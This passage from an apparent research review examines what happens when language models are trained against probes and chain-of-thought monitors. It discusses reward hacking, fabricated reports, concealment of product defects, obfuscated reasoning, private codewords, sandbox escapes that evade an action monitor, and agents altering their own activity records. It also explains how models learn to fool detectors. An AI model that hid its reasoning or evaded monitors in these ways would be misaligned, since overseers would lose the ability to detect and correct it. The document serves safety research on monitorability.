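With these rewards, honesty yields more reward than hacking only if the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by more than 65 percentage points. The judge fell just short of that gap and the probe fell far short, so the model had a reason to hack even before it learned to evade either one. The plain penalties therefore failed partly because the alarms were weak, and a better probe might have done much better in the same experiment.

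Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's robustness may matter more than its accuracy, since the simulated monitors matched or beat real ones of equal or higher accuracy. The table only partly supports this, because the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy also catches far more hacks, an advantage unrelated to randomness. The fairest comparison is between the probe and the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy. The gap between true and false positive rates is 41 points for the probe and 40 for the simulated monitor, and the simulated monitor did at least as well.

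### Stronger signals and more evasion

The researchers then varied how much the probe's score affected training. They tried penalties that grew with the score, penalties with a threshold, and dropping flagged answers. They also changed the size of the penalty and the threshold.

Runs hacked less often the more the monitor dominated the reward (a correlation of −0.65). Stronger monitoring also went with more representation drift, but this correlation was much weaker, with a magnitude of 0.24, so monitoring strength accounts for only about 6% of the variation in drift. The effect was clearest at the extreme, when a penalty that grew with the score had twice the weight of a correct solution. In that setting, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that didn't attempt the problem, such as a program that returned its input unchanged. These answers had low probe scores and very large drift, averaging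 −0.62 in the collapsed runs with probes.

Dropping flagged samples from the training data prevented drift but not hacking. Even with perfect labels, it failed to prevent hacking in four of ten runs. The labels covered only successful hacks, meaning wrong solutions that passed because the model had overwritten the tests. Correct solutions that also overwrote the tests stayed in the training data, as did failed attempts, so training continued to reinforce overwriting.

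One run shows that an alarm can look successful during training while getting worse at detecting hacks. The probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of answers, all of them wrongly. Over 400 steps the flags almost disappeared, and the model never took up hacking. But the activations had drifted, and when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on known hacks, it caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training. The probe got worse even though the model had no hacks to hide and training had only removed false alarms.

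A probe trained on hacks from the same environment also stopped the hacking. When the researchers repeated the three runs that had supplied its examples, with the data in the same order, there was no hacking and no drift. In seven runs with the data in a new order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift averaged −0.32, at least as large as with the original probe. Developers can rarely afford a large training run just to collect examples for a repeat.

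### Better designs

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons in the other two environments. They lowered the monitor's threshold, replaced some of the hardest tasks with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. When the monitor was a probe, they also dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. In the coding environment, easier tasks had cut the share of unmonitored runs that hacked from 100% to 60%.

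In medical chat, the improved probe reduced the hacking rate by 22.4 points compared with no monitor, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by only 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced hacking about as much without lowering performance. In the biography environment, the judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points and the probe by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of the false statements in its own data but only about 30% of those that emerged in training.

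A threshold that suits training can make a probe useless to human reviewers. The improved probe succeeded in medical chat, but to catch 75% of the sycophantic answers in a test set, it flagged 48% of the good ones. The hacking rate does not reflect these false positives. They are tolerable in training, because dropping a good answer only wastes some data. If the probe were used as an alarm on the service with 1,000,000 interactions described earlier, it would produce about 481,000 false alarms.

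The results come from one small model with known loopholes, and the researchers used examples from each environment to set thresholds. They stress that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance.

### Preferences from a probe

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* reports more encouraging results. Wehner and Fritz had Gemma-3-1B, a model with no safety training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic internet comments. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic reply to each comment, then trained the model with DPO to prefer the less toxic one. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with an ordinary text classifier in place of the probe, and again with the average score of ten probes.

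| | Text classifier | One probe | Ten probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies after training (23% before) | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| AUROC of the probes used in training | – | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| AUROC of held-out probes | 0.866 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| AUROC of newly trained probes | 0.770 | 0.926 | 0.992 |

Probes detected toxicity more easily after the model was trained on probe scores than after it was trained on the classifier, even when those probes had not been used in training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that when probe scores determine which reply is preferred, DPO encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish it from the rejected reply.

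The probes survived for a simpler reason. The probe scored the replies once, using the original model's activations, and was not used again during training, so training could not reward later shifts in the activations. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the probe scored new answers at every step. The DPO result is therefore good evidence about training on fixed preference data but weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

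Wehner and Fritz also tried the most direct method, passing the gradient through the probe. They trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the probe term and to 35% with it. After training with the term, the original probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after training without it, and a newly trained probe reached 0.973. The original probe still worked well, but the penalty had barely changed the model's behaviour.

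Each result comes from one seed, and the researchers describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 comments, so the rates in the table correspond to only 11 to 15 toxic replies. The model has just a billion parameters. Toxicity, unlike deception, is easy to see in the text.

Many different directions can detect the same property. Wehner and Fritz trained each of the ten probes on a different 500 examples, and the average cosine similarity between their weights was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. Training a model to evade one of these probes could easily leave the others working, which makes it less surprising that a held-out probe still worked.

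### Does a penalty alone shift the activations?

Taufeeque and colleagues' *Atlas* and the study by Wong and colleagues agree that models learn to produce text that a detector misjudges, but they disagree about why the models' activations change. The *Atlas* attributes this drift to reinforcement learning in general, while Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary penalty in the reward is enough to make a model shift its activations away from a probe.

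Theory supports the *Atlas*, but background drift does not easily explain what Wong and colleagues saw. The drift was concentrated around the layer that the probe read, and it grew with the strength of the monitor. It was absent when they dropped flagged answers, even though the models trained that way took just as many steps and some learned to hack. The comparison is imperfect because dropping answers leaves less data in each update and may change the weights less.

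Both findings could be right. The activations that a probe reads also help determine the next words. When training reinforces a low-scoring answer, it may strengthen the internal states that produced it, and those states may appear on other texts. The penalty would then cause drift without rewarding it directly. Comparing penalised and unpenalised runs whose weights have changed by the same amount could test this conjecture.

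The set-ups also differ in ways that could matter. Wong and colleagues kept the weight of the KL penalty at 0.001 throughout, so even a KL of 100 would subtract only 0.1 from the reward, compared with a reward of 3.5 for a successful hack. Their models could therefore move far from the starting point, whereas the honest models in the *Atlas* depended on a strong KL penalty. Their probe also used a small neural network rather than a single direction.

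A third comparison comes from Fel and colleagues, who used probe scores both with and without a gradient through the probe. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target number. After ten updates without a penalty, it opened the file in nearly every attempt. Penalties based on its activations almost eliminated the cheating. The other experiment concerned harmful answers from Mistral and Llama models.

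| Accuracy of the original probe | Before | Score in the reward | Gradient through the probe | New probe after the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The gradient causes most of the drop in probe performance. For harmful answers, the original probe's AUROC was also 0.87 after training without any harm penalty, so putting the score in the reward lowered it by at most 0.03.

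This seems to favour the *Atlas*, but AUROC can miss the kind of drift that Wong and colleagues measured. Suppose two deceptive answers score 0.90 and 0.70, two honest ones score 0.40 and 0.30, and training lowers every score by 0.25. The deceptive answers still score above the honest ones, so the AUROC stays at 1. But an alarm with a threshold of 0.60 now catches one deceptive answer instead of two. Wehner and Fritz think something similar happened in their experiment with the gradient, where scores fell but their order hardly changed. A developer can fix this by lowering the threshold if someone notices the drift and has labelled examples for the new model.

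The results for new probes are also limited, because Fel and colleagues tested the probes by feeding the trained model fixed sets of texts, such as the original model's attempts at the puzzles. A high score means that the trained model still represents the old kind of cheating differently from honest work, but the same probe might miss a new kind that the model picked up in training.

### Does the probe still explain anything?

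These experiments mostly test the probe as an alarm. To find out whether it still works as an explanation, researchers would have to run a causal test before and after training.

A probe can still detect a feature after a model has been trained to rely on it less. In one experiment, every waterbird in a bird classifier's training photographs appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the classifier learned to rely on the background. It was right only 51.6% of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background. Fel and colleagues penalised the background direction's influence on the classifier's output, and accuracy on that combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%. With three versions of the penalty, the original probe still detected the background with an AUROC near 1.

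After the training, that probe detected water as well as before. But "it chose waterbird because of the water", which had been a fair explanation of many errors, was now mostly false. The researchers made this change deliberately. If training did the same to a language model by accident, a deception probe could keep its AUROC while the thing it detects stopped affecting what the model writes. A developer who checked only the AUROC would not notice.

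A Stanford student project comes closest to a causal test before and after training on a probe. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-0.5B would solve an arithmetic puzzle, with an AUROC of 0.982. They then pushed the model's activations along the probe's direction at the end of its reasoning, let it finish, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy after an equally large push in a random direction. The difference was between −7 and +2 points at the three strengths tested, so the probe predicted correct answers, but pushing along its direction had no clear effect on them.

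Next they used the probe's score as the entire reward. Over 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, every answer eventually contained at least three of the stock features of careful reasoning, such as "step by step", whether or not the arithmetic was right. The probe had learned to associate these features with correct answers.

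Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the causal test on the model from the first run. At the middle strength, the probe's direction beat the random one by 8.3 points. Another direction that predicted correctness, but had not been used as the reward, showed no such effect. They conclude that training turned a direction that only predicted correctness into one that partly controls it.

The evidence for this is thin. Accuracy was 23.7% with no push, 25.3% with a push along the probe's direction and 17.0% with a random push, so most of the 8.3-point gap between the two pushes came from the random one lowering accuracy. The gap was 4.1 points at the lowest strength and −5.2 at the highest. With about 100 puzzles per condition, the standard error of such a gap is roughly 6 points, so the 8.3-point gap could easily be chance. The causal tests cover one task and one model with half a billion parameters.

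Even if the effect is real, it would not make the probe a good explanation, because a direction has to represent what its label says as well as influence the output. After this training, the probe gave nearly every answer a score close to 1 although two thirds of them were wrong, so a high score no longer indicated a correct answer.

To test the cabinet agent properly, researchers would first remove the deception direction from its activations before training and count how often it still fabricates a label. If it fabricates in 24 of 30 runs normally and in 6 of 30 without the direction, the probe detects something that contributes to the fabrication. After training, the researchers would repeat the test with the old direction and with a newly fitted one, using enough runs to detect any remaining fabrications.

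The new direction needs its own test because a refitted probe may not detect the same thing as the original. In one example from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a freshly fitted harmfulness probe gave its highest score to the word "bomb" in an answer that was harmless on average. It may have been detecting a dangerous topic rather than a harmful answer. Such a probe could restore a high AUROC, since harmful answers often mention dangerous things, and still give a reviewer the wrong reason for the alarm.

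## Written reasoning as explanation and alarm

A chain of thought is easier for people and monitors to use than a probe's score because it is already in words. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. A model can be monitorable even if its written reasoning explains little about how it works.

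### A plan without the reasons

Suppose the cabinet agent writes, "The label is unreadable, so I'll make a file with the same name and send that." The sentence leaves out most of what led to the decision, such as why the model would make the job look finished instead of reporting the problem. It is a poor explanation, but it is enough for an alarm, because the monitor can see from it what the agent is about to do in time to block the email.

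In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) offer a way to think about when monitoring a model's written reasoning works. Training teaches a model to write whatever reasoning helps it produce a well-rewarded output. The monitor uses the same text to predict whether the output will be bad. It succeeds if that text also contains the information the monitor needs, but ordinary training does nothing to guarantee this.

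The length of the task matters too, because a language model can do only a limited amount of work between one token and the next. On a long problem, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. A plan with many steps is therefore hard to carry out without writing some of it down, but a model may be able to tell a one-line lie without writing out any reasoning.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness and monitorability separately. In the faithfulness test, a predictor sees a model's answer and reasoning on one question and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different one. The score depends on how much the reasoning improves the predictions. In the monitorability test, something inserted into the prompt changes the model's answer, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning has to detect the influence.

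The results could differ for the ticket model. Suppose it writes, "The hint says £37, and the sum agrees." A monitor would easily detect the hint. But if the tickets cost £15 each and the hint were still £37, a predictor could not tell from the text whether the model would copy the hint or work out the correct answer, £40.

### What the reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors that read a model's chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only its actions. It also found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, and that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes the advantage of reading the chain of thought, rather than only actions and outputs, as potentially very large.

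*Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate, which is the share of good cases it does not flag. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

Written reasoning has also helped in real incidents. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026), who works at the AI evaluator METR, reports that agents that recently hacked other companies left a lot of evidence in their reasoning and in system logs, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. In one OpenAI incident Rein cites, a monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Rein adds that such records help only if the agent cannot tamper with them.

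### Pressure on the reasoning

Developers who can detect a bad plan in a model's reasoning may want to penalise it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). According to Anwar and colleagues, access to the reasoning substantially improved monitoring, but training directly against the monitor can teach a model to keep misbehaving while making this harder to read in its reasoning.

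For example, suppose the cabinet agent earns 1.0 for a job that looks finished and 0.5 for admitting that the label is unreadable, and loses 0.8 if a monitor flags its reasoning.

| Reasoning | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll make a replacement label" | Fabricates | 0.2 |
| "I'll tell the user" | Admits the problem | 0.5 |
| "I'll finish the task now" | Fabricates | 1.0 |

With the penalty, honesty earns more reward than an openly stated plan to fabricate. But bland reasoning followed by a fabrication earns the most, just as evasive lies did against the lie detector, so training will favour it once the agent has sampled it. The reasoning then no longer alerts the monitor, and it also becomes a worse explanation, because it gives an innocent reason for a dishonest act.

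Keeping the monitor away from the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because reinforcement learning also reinforces the reasoning that came before a well-rewarded output. Suppose a grader sees only final reports and penalises any mention of a replacement file. Reasoning that mentions the file tends to lead to reports that mention it, so training can make both less common. The model also uses the same weights to write the reasoning and the report, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. Anwar and colleagues cite research by Hadida and colleagues in which supervising only the outputs led models to obfuscate their reasoning, even on tasks they had not seen in training.

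A developer could reduce the first effect by applying the grader's reward only to the report's tokens, but habits could still spread through the shared weights. Using separate models for the reasoning and the report would address both effects, but the developer would have to train and run two models.

OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in the models whose reasoning had accidentally been visible to graders, so a little direct pressure on reasoning may do no noticeable harm. But OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure would eventually reduce monitorability.

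### Two proxies

Developers would like to know whether monitoring will keep working before they encounter a model that tries to hide its plans. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies two proxies for this. The first is no-CoT capability, which is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that does this well has less need to write a plan down. The second is CoT controllability, which is how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains. A model with this ability could leave out the incriminating parts.

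A model's ability to reason without writing out its steps (its no-CoT capability) improves with pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing, and that some changes to a model's architecture also helped.

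This problem is harder to fix than the accidental grading, because developers want lower perplexity from pretraining. They could stop grading the reasoning without losing much, but they cannot stop improving perplexity without giving up much of the progress in their models. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all leading companies to publish how their models' abilities without chain-of-thought change with perplexity.

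The evidence on whether models can control their written reasoning has changed within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or avoid certain keywords. The leading models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised these rates only slightly.

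Reinforcement learning seemed to help at that point, because the controllability of one open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. By November, however, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. The two findings are compatible, since the earlier one came from a single small model with a narrow kind of training, but that earlier result is no longer very reassuring.

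Both proxies measure what a model can do, but monitorability also depends on what it does without being asked. A model may write out its reasoning even when it could solve the problem silently. It may also leave out an embarrassing motive that it had no reason to mention, even if it cannot avoid a keyword on request. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether higher controllability lowers monitorability, but cites one study in which controllability predicted which models would obfuscate after training on documents about monitoring. OpenAI accepts that the proxies are imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

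### The position in December 2026

UK AISI reached a similar view from its tests of unreleased models. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in these tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out a solution, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

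Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI explicitly instructed the models in these tests and has no figures on how often models do the same in ordinary use.

Another test used a monitor that saw only actions while models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off the alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complicated actions. The test suggests that developers who can no longer monitor a model's reasoning cannot simply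 rely on watching its actions. It is not evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring has failed, because the monitor never read the reasoning.

The developers also report declines. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical blog post, quotes OpenAI's safety report on Astra as saying that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The post predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it. UK AISI is less pessimistic and considers monitoring still useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

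The behavior of Astra's agents gives the milder view some support. According to 凤凰网, they sometimes tried to alter records of their own activity, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. So far, the ability to hide reasoning has grown faster than any visible tendency to use it against monitors.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

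If training can make reasoning less informative, it might also make it more informative. The obvious method is to reward a model when a monitor judges its output correctly, but Anwar and colleagues note that an earlier attempt produced only limited and inconsistent gains. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a version of this method in which one language model supplies judgements during training and three others serve as monitors in the evaluation. Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels for bad behaviour.

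Their measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the cabinet agent fabricates a label half the time. Someone who sees only the prompt might as well toss a coin, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning always reveals what the agent will do, the mutual information between reasoning and output is 1 bit. If the agent writes "I'll finish the task now" every time, it is 0. If the reasoning points to the right outcome 90% of the time, it is

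1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits.

In training, the model writes several chains of thought for each prompt, each followed by an output. The researchers then compute how probable each output is after its own reasoning and after the other samples' reasoning. The reward is

(1 ÷ output length) × [log P(output | own reasoning) − log (average P(output | each reasoning))].

Suppose there are two samples, and the whole output is treated as one token. In the first sample, the agent writes that it will tell the user about the label, and then does. In the second, it plans to fabricate. If the honest output has a probability of 0.8 after the first chain of thought and 0.2 after the second, the average is 0.5, and the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.47. If both chains of thought were equally vague, the output would be equally probable after either, and the reward would be 0.

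A frank plan to fabricate can receive the same reward as a frank plan to be honest, so this reward gives the model no reason to hide a bad plan. The researchers also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the reasoning, to concentrate on the worst cases.

The reward has a loophole, however, because the model itself computes the probabilities. It could write "cloudy" before every fabrication and "sunny" before every honest report. The mutual information would be a full bit, and a human reader would learn nothing. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far training may change which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. They measure the change by the χ² divergence, which for two possible outputs is

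(new probability)² ÷ (old probability), summed over both outputs, minus 1.

If the original model fabricated 10% of the time after "cloudy", raising that to 90% would give a chi-squared divergence of 0.9² ÷ 0.1 + 0.1² ÷ 0.9 − 1 = 7.1. The researchers set limits of between 0.4 and 1. A rise to 20% would give only 0.11, so the limits discourage private codes but still allow small shifts in meaning.

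### Three degraded models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less useful to monitors. The first, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to keep its reasoning short, which saves money but leaves out steps. Another language model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On hard science questions, the average rating had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. Rewarding longer reasoning was competitive with the method in this experiment.

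The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. The third, another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, had been trained on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that would read its reasoning and threatened a shutdown if the monitor found signs of concealment. The model learned to disguise its strategy even though none of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning and nobody penalised its reasoning.

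| | Coding, before | Coding, after | Defects, before | Defects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that cheat or deny a defect | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of these that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Uncaught, as a share of all answers | about 85% | about 17% | about 34% | about 2% |

(The percentages for defects cover only cases where the product had one.)

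Monitoring improved greatly in both cases, and in the coding experiment the monitor's false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning does not explain the coding result. A comparison model rewarded for every token of reasoning wrote about as much, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

The method still did not fully restore monitorability. The coding monitor missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. The third model had denied defects in only 0.7% of cases before it was trained to conceal them. The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too strong for the mathematics problems and coding.

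The reward made the models more honest even though it did not favour honesty. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which the model behaves as before but writes what it is doing, from replacement, in which it switches to different reasoning and different behaviour. To test which had happened in the coding model, they had one version write code from the other's reasoning. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning. The cheating model could already write correct code after suitable reasoning, and the new training made such reasoning more common.

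Replacement is welcome here, but the method does not guarantee an improvement. In another model, the most informative reasoning might belong to a harmful strategy. The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that had not been degraded, each on a different safety benchmark. Unsafe answers fell from 25.7% to 19.0% on the first benchmark and from 31.1% to 22.4% on the second, but rose slightly on the third, from 21.9% to 22.8%. Monitors and a linear probe on the activations became better at predicting unsafe answers on all three benchmarks. On the first, the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, rose from 71.4% to 80.2%.

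### Better prediction or better explanation?

Reasoning scores well on mutual information when it predicts the output, which is the main requirement for an alarm. The ticket model could score well by writing "I will answer £37" without mentioning the hint. Anwar and colleagues checked for the simplest version of this by deleting copies of the final answer from the reasoning, and the monitoring results hardly changed. They also tested faithfulness more directly by measuring how much the reasoning affected the output and whether the two agreed.

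Both measures improved on the coding and product-defect tasks. Before the new training, the coding model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that hardcoded the test answers. Afterwards, its description more often matched its program. On the safety benchmarks, the reasoning agreed better with the final answer, and so predicted it better, but had no more influence on it than before.

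Another test measured the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. For the model with shortened reasoning, the share rose from 37% to between 41% and 42%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so this is weak support. In these experiments, the evidence for better alarms is strong, while the evidence for better explanations comes mostly from the two models that had learned to deceive.

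The method also helps little when the prompt already determines what a model will do. If the cabinet agent always fabricates its report, it is equally likely to do so after any reasoning, so a confession is not rewarded for predicting the fabrication. The reasoning could be rewarded only for predicting details such as the report's wording. A model that misbehaves every time should be easier to catch by other means, but this is also the case in which a reader would most want candid reasoning.

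The researchers also have not shown that the gains would persist after further training or in a model that tries to evade monitors. They regard both as open questions, particularly as models get better at reasoning without writing. This training can encourage a model to write down what it would otherwise leave out, but a model that no longer needs the text to solve a problem could become harder to influence through that text.

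### What developers say about training

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls chain-of-thought monitorability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI's March post on controllability refers to an ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its leading models. OpenAI also promised to report controllability and monitorability scores for future models, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking. After the accidental grading, it kept its policy against such grading and said it was improving its checks.

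Anthropic appears to have a similar policy. Anwar and colleagues cite its November 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 as evidence that leading developers avoid direct pressure on the style or content of reasoning. According to Anwar and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to.

OpenAI's commitment is limited by the word "directly," so it still allows rewards for outputs, which can also change the reasoning, and improvements in pretraining that reduce the model's need to write out its reasoning. Yet it would seem to rule out the mutual-information method, which deliberately changes the probabilities of reasoning tokens. Anwar and colleagues present their method as an extension of current protections because it doesn't reveal to the model what any monitor is looking for. Before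 adopting it, a developer would have to decide whether its policy is meant to prevent all training on reasoning or only training that rewards concealment.

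## Ways to preserve both roles and what they cost

A developer who trains a model on one tool's readings can still check the finished model with another tool if the two tools miss different things. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the tools from missing the same things.

### What independence is worth

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 deceptive reports. An alarm misses 10% of them, and a reviewer who reads an explanation of every report also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses 10 of the 100 reports that the alarm missed, so 1% of the total get past both. If the reviewer misses the same 100 reports as the alarm, 10% get past both.

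When one probe supplies both the alarm and the explanation, the share of false reports that escape both checks tends towards 10%. Suppose the cabinet agent words its false report so that the probe scores it at only 0.15. The alarm does not go off, and the reviewer's screen shows no peak on "printable return label" to draw attention to the claim. A careful reviewer may still find the lie by comparing the report with the record of the agent's actions, so the alarm and the reviewer rarely miss all the same reports. If the low scores lead the reviewer to miss 60 of the 100 reports that the alarm missed, instead of 10, then 6% of all false reports escape.

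Training on the probe can make this much worse. If the model learns wording that the probe misses half the time, up to 50% of the lies could get past both the alarm and a reviewer who relies on the probe. If the reviewer had an independent explanation and still missed 10% of the lies, only 5% would get past both.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer sees every report. Reviewers usually see only the reports the alarm has flagged, so they cannot catch any it missed. If their errors are independent of the alarm's, they would also wrongly dismiss 90 of the 900 flagged reports, and 19% would be missed in total.

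| Arrangement | What it preserves | How it can fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tool | A test that training has not influenced | It has the same blind spots as the tool used in training | Discarded models |
| Retrained probe | An accurate alarm for the new model | The labelled examples lack the new kind of bad behaviour | Labels |
| Several differing tools | A chance to catch what one tool misses | The tools fail together | False alarms to review |
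| Rewards from a frozen copy | Scores that do not depend on the trained model's activations | The model learns wording that the probe misjudges | Running a second model during training |
| Separate tools for explanation and alarm | An explanation without the alarm's errors | The same change misleads both tools | Reviewers' time |

### Held-out tools

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 essay, argues that a measure of good behaviour is much more useful for evaluation if developers have not trained on it. Developers therefore have to decide which measures to train on and which to hold back. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that this choice also affects the cost of retraining.

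In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott illustrates the benefit of holding out a tool with two people, Alice and Bob, who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. Each asks candidates to translate one sentence. Bob announces the test on a poster, so whoever walks past can look up the translation. Alice's test works like a held-out tool: she stops passers-by without warning, so the first to succeed probably speaks French.

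A second held-out tool can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first tool's, but it adds nothing if it makes the same errors. In MacDermott's main example, 9 aligned models and 9 misaligned ones out of 100 pass the test. If a second, equally good test makes independent errors, an average of 8.1 aligned models and 0.9 misaligned ones pass both, so a model that passes both is 90% likely to be aligned. But the developer needs about 11 training runs to find a model that passes both tests, up from five or six with one test.

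The arrangement is much less attractive when the tests are weaker and aligned models are rarer. MacDermott calculates that if only 1% of models are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A model would have to pass seven such tests, all independent, to raise that chance above 50%.

Developers also have to find out whether their tools are independent. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review of the experiments, distinguishes between tools that deteriorate together when a model trains against one of them and tools that share blind spots from the start. It suggests holding out probes trained on different data and at different layers. The results of Wong and colleagues support using a distant layer, since the early layer they checked did not drift. Their language-model judges were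 less independent, as the held-out judges also became much less accurate.

A developer could train a test model against one tool and measure how much worse the other tools perform on the misbehaviour that remains. This requires an extra training run and enough labelled misbehaviour to score every tool. The supply of tools is also limited, and a commenter on the review warns that the serious problems begin once a developer has trained on all the reliable ones.

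### Retraining a probe

A developer can fit a new probe to the finished model instead of protecting an old one from training. Fitting the probe takes little computation, but labelling the examples may take a lot of work. If a person needs five minutes to judge each of 1,500 answers, labelling takes 125 hours. The developer can avoid this work by running old labelled texts through the finished model, but the new probe is then fitted without examples of any kind of misbehaviour that first appeared during training.

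*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests a more frequent version, which updates the probes after every change to the model and lets the gradient pass through them. For harmfulness, it reused the same 1,500 labelled answers for every update. Models trained against fixed probes learned to satisfy them while still giving harmful answers. Models trained against updated probes became less harmful, and probes fitted from scratch afterwards worked about as well as on the original models. The method also made Qwen3-14B more honest. On a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes and to 0.75 with several per layer, with no loss of general ability.

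As a side effect of the harmfulness training, the models almost never refused openly. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially Mistral's, broke down into disrupted text. A probe penalises harmful content but does not specify what a good answer is. The answers also become less useful as explanations, because a reader who gets a recipe instead of an open refusal can't tell why the help is missing.

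Retraining the probe may matter less in reinforcement learning. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that Taufeeque and colleagues found in the *Atlas* that periodic retraining made little difference to how often their models ended up honest. A likely reason is that they put the probe's score in the reward, which mainly changes what the model writes, and retraining a probe on old examples does not help with new wording.

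### Several differing tools

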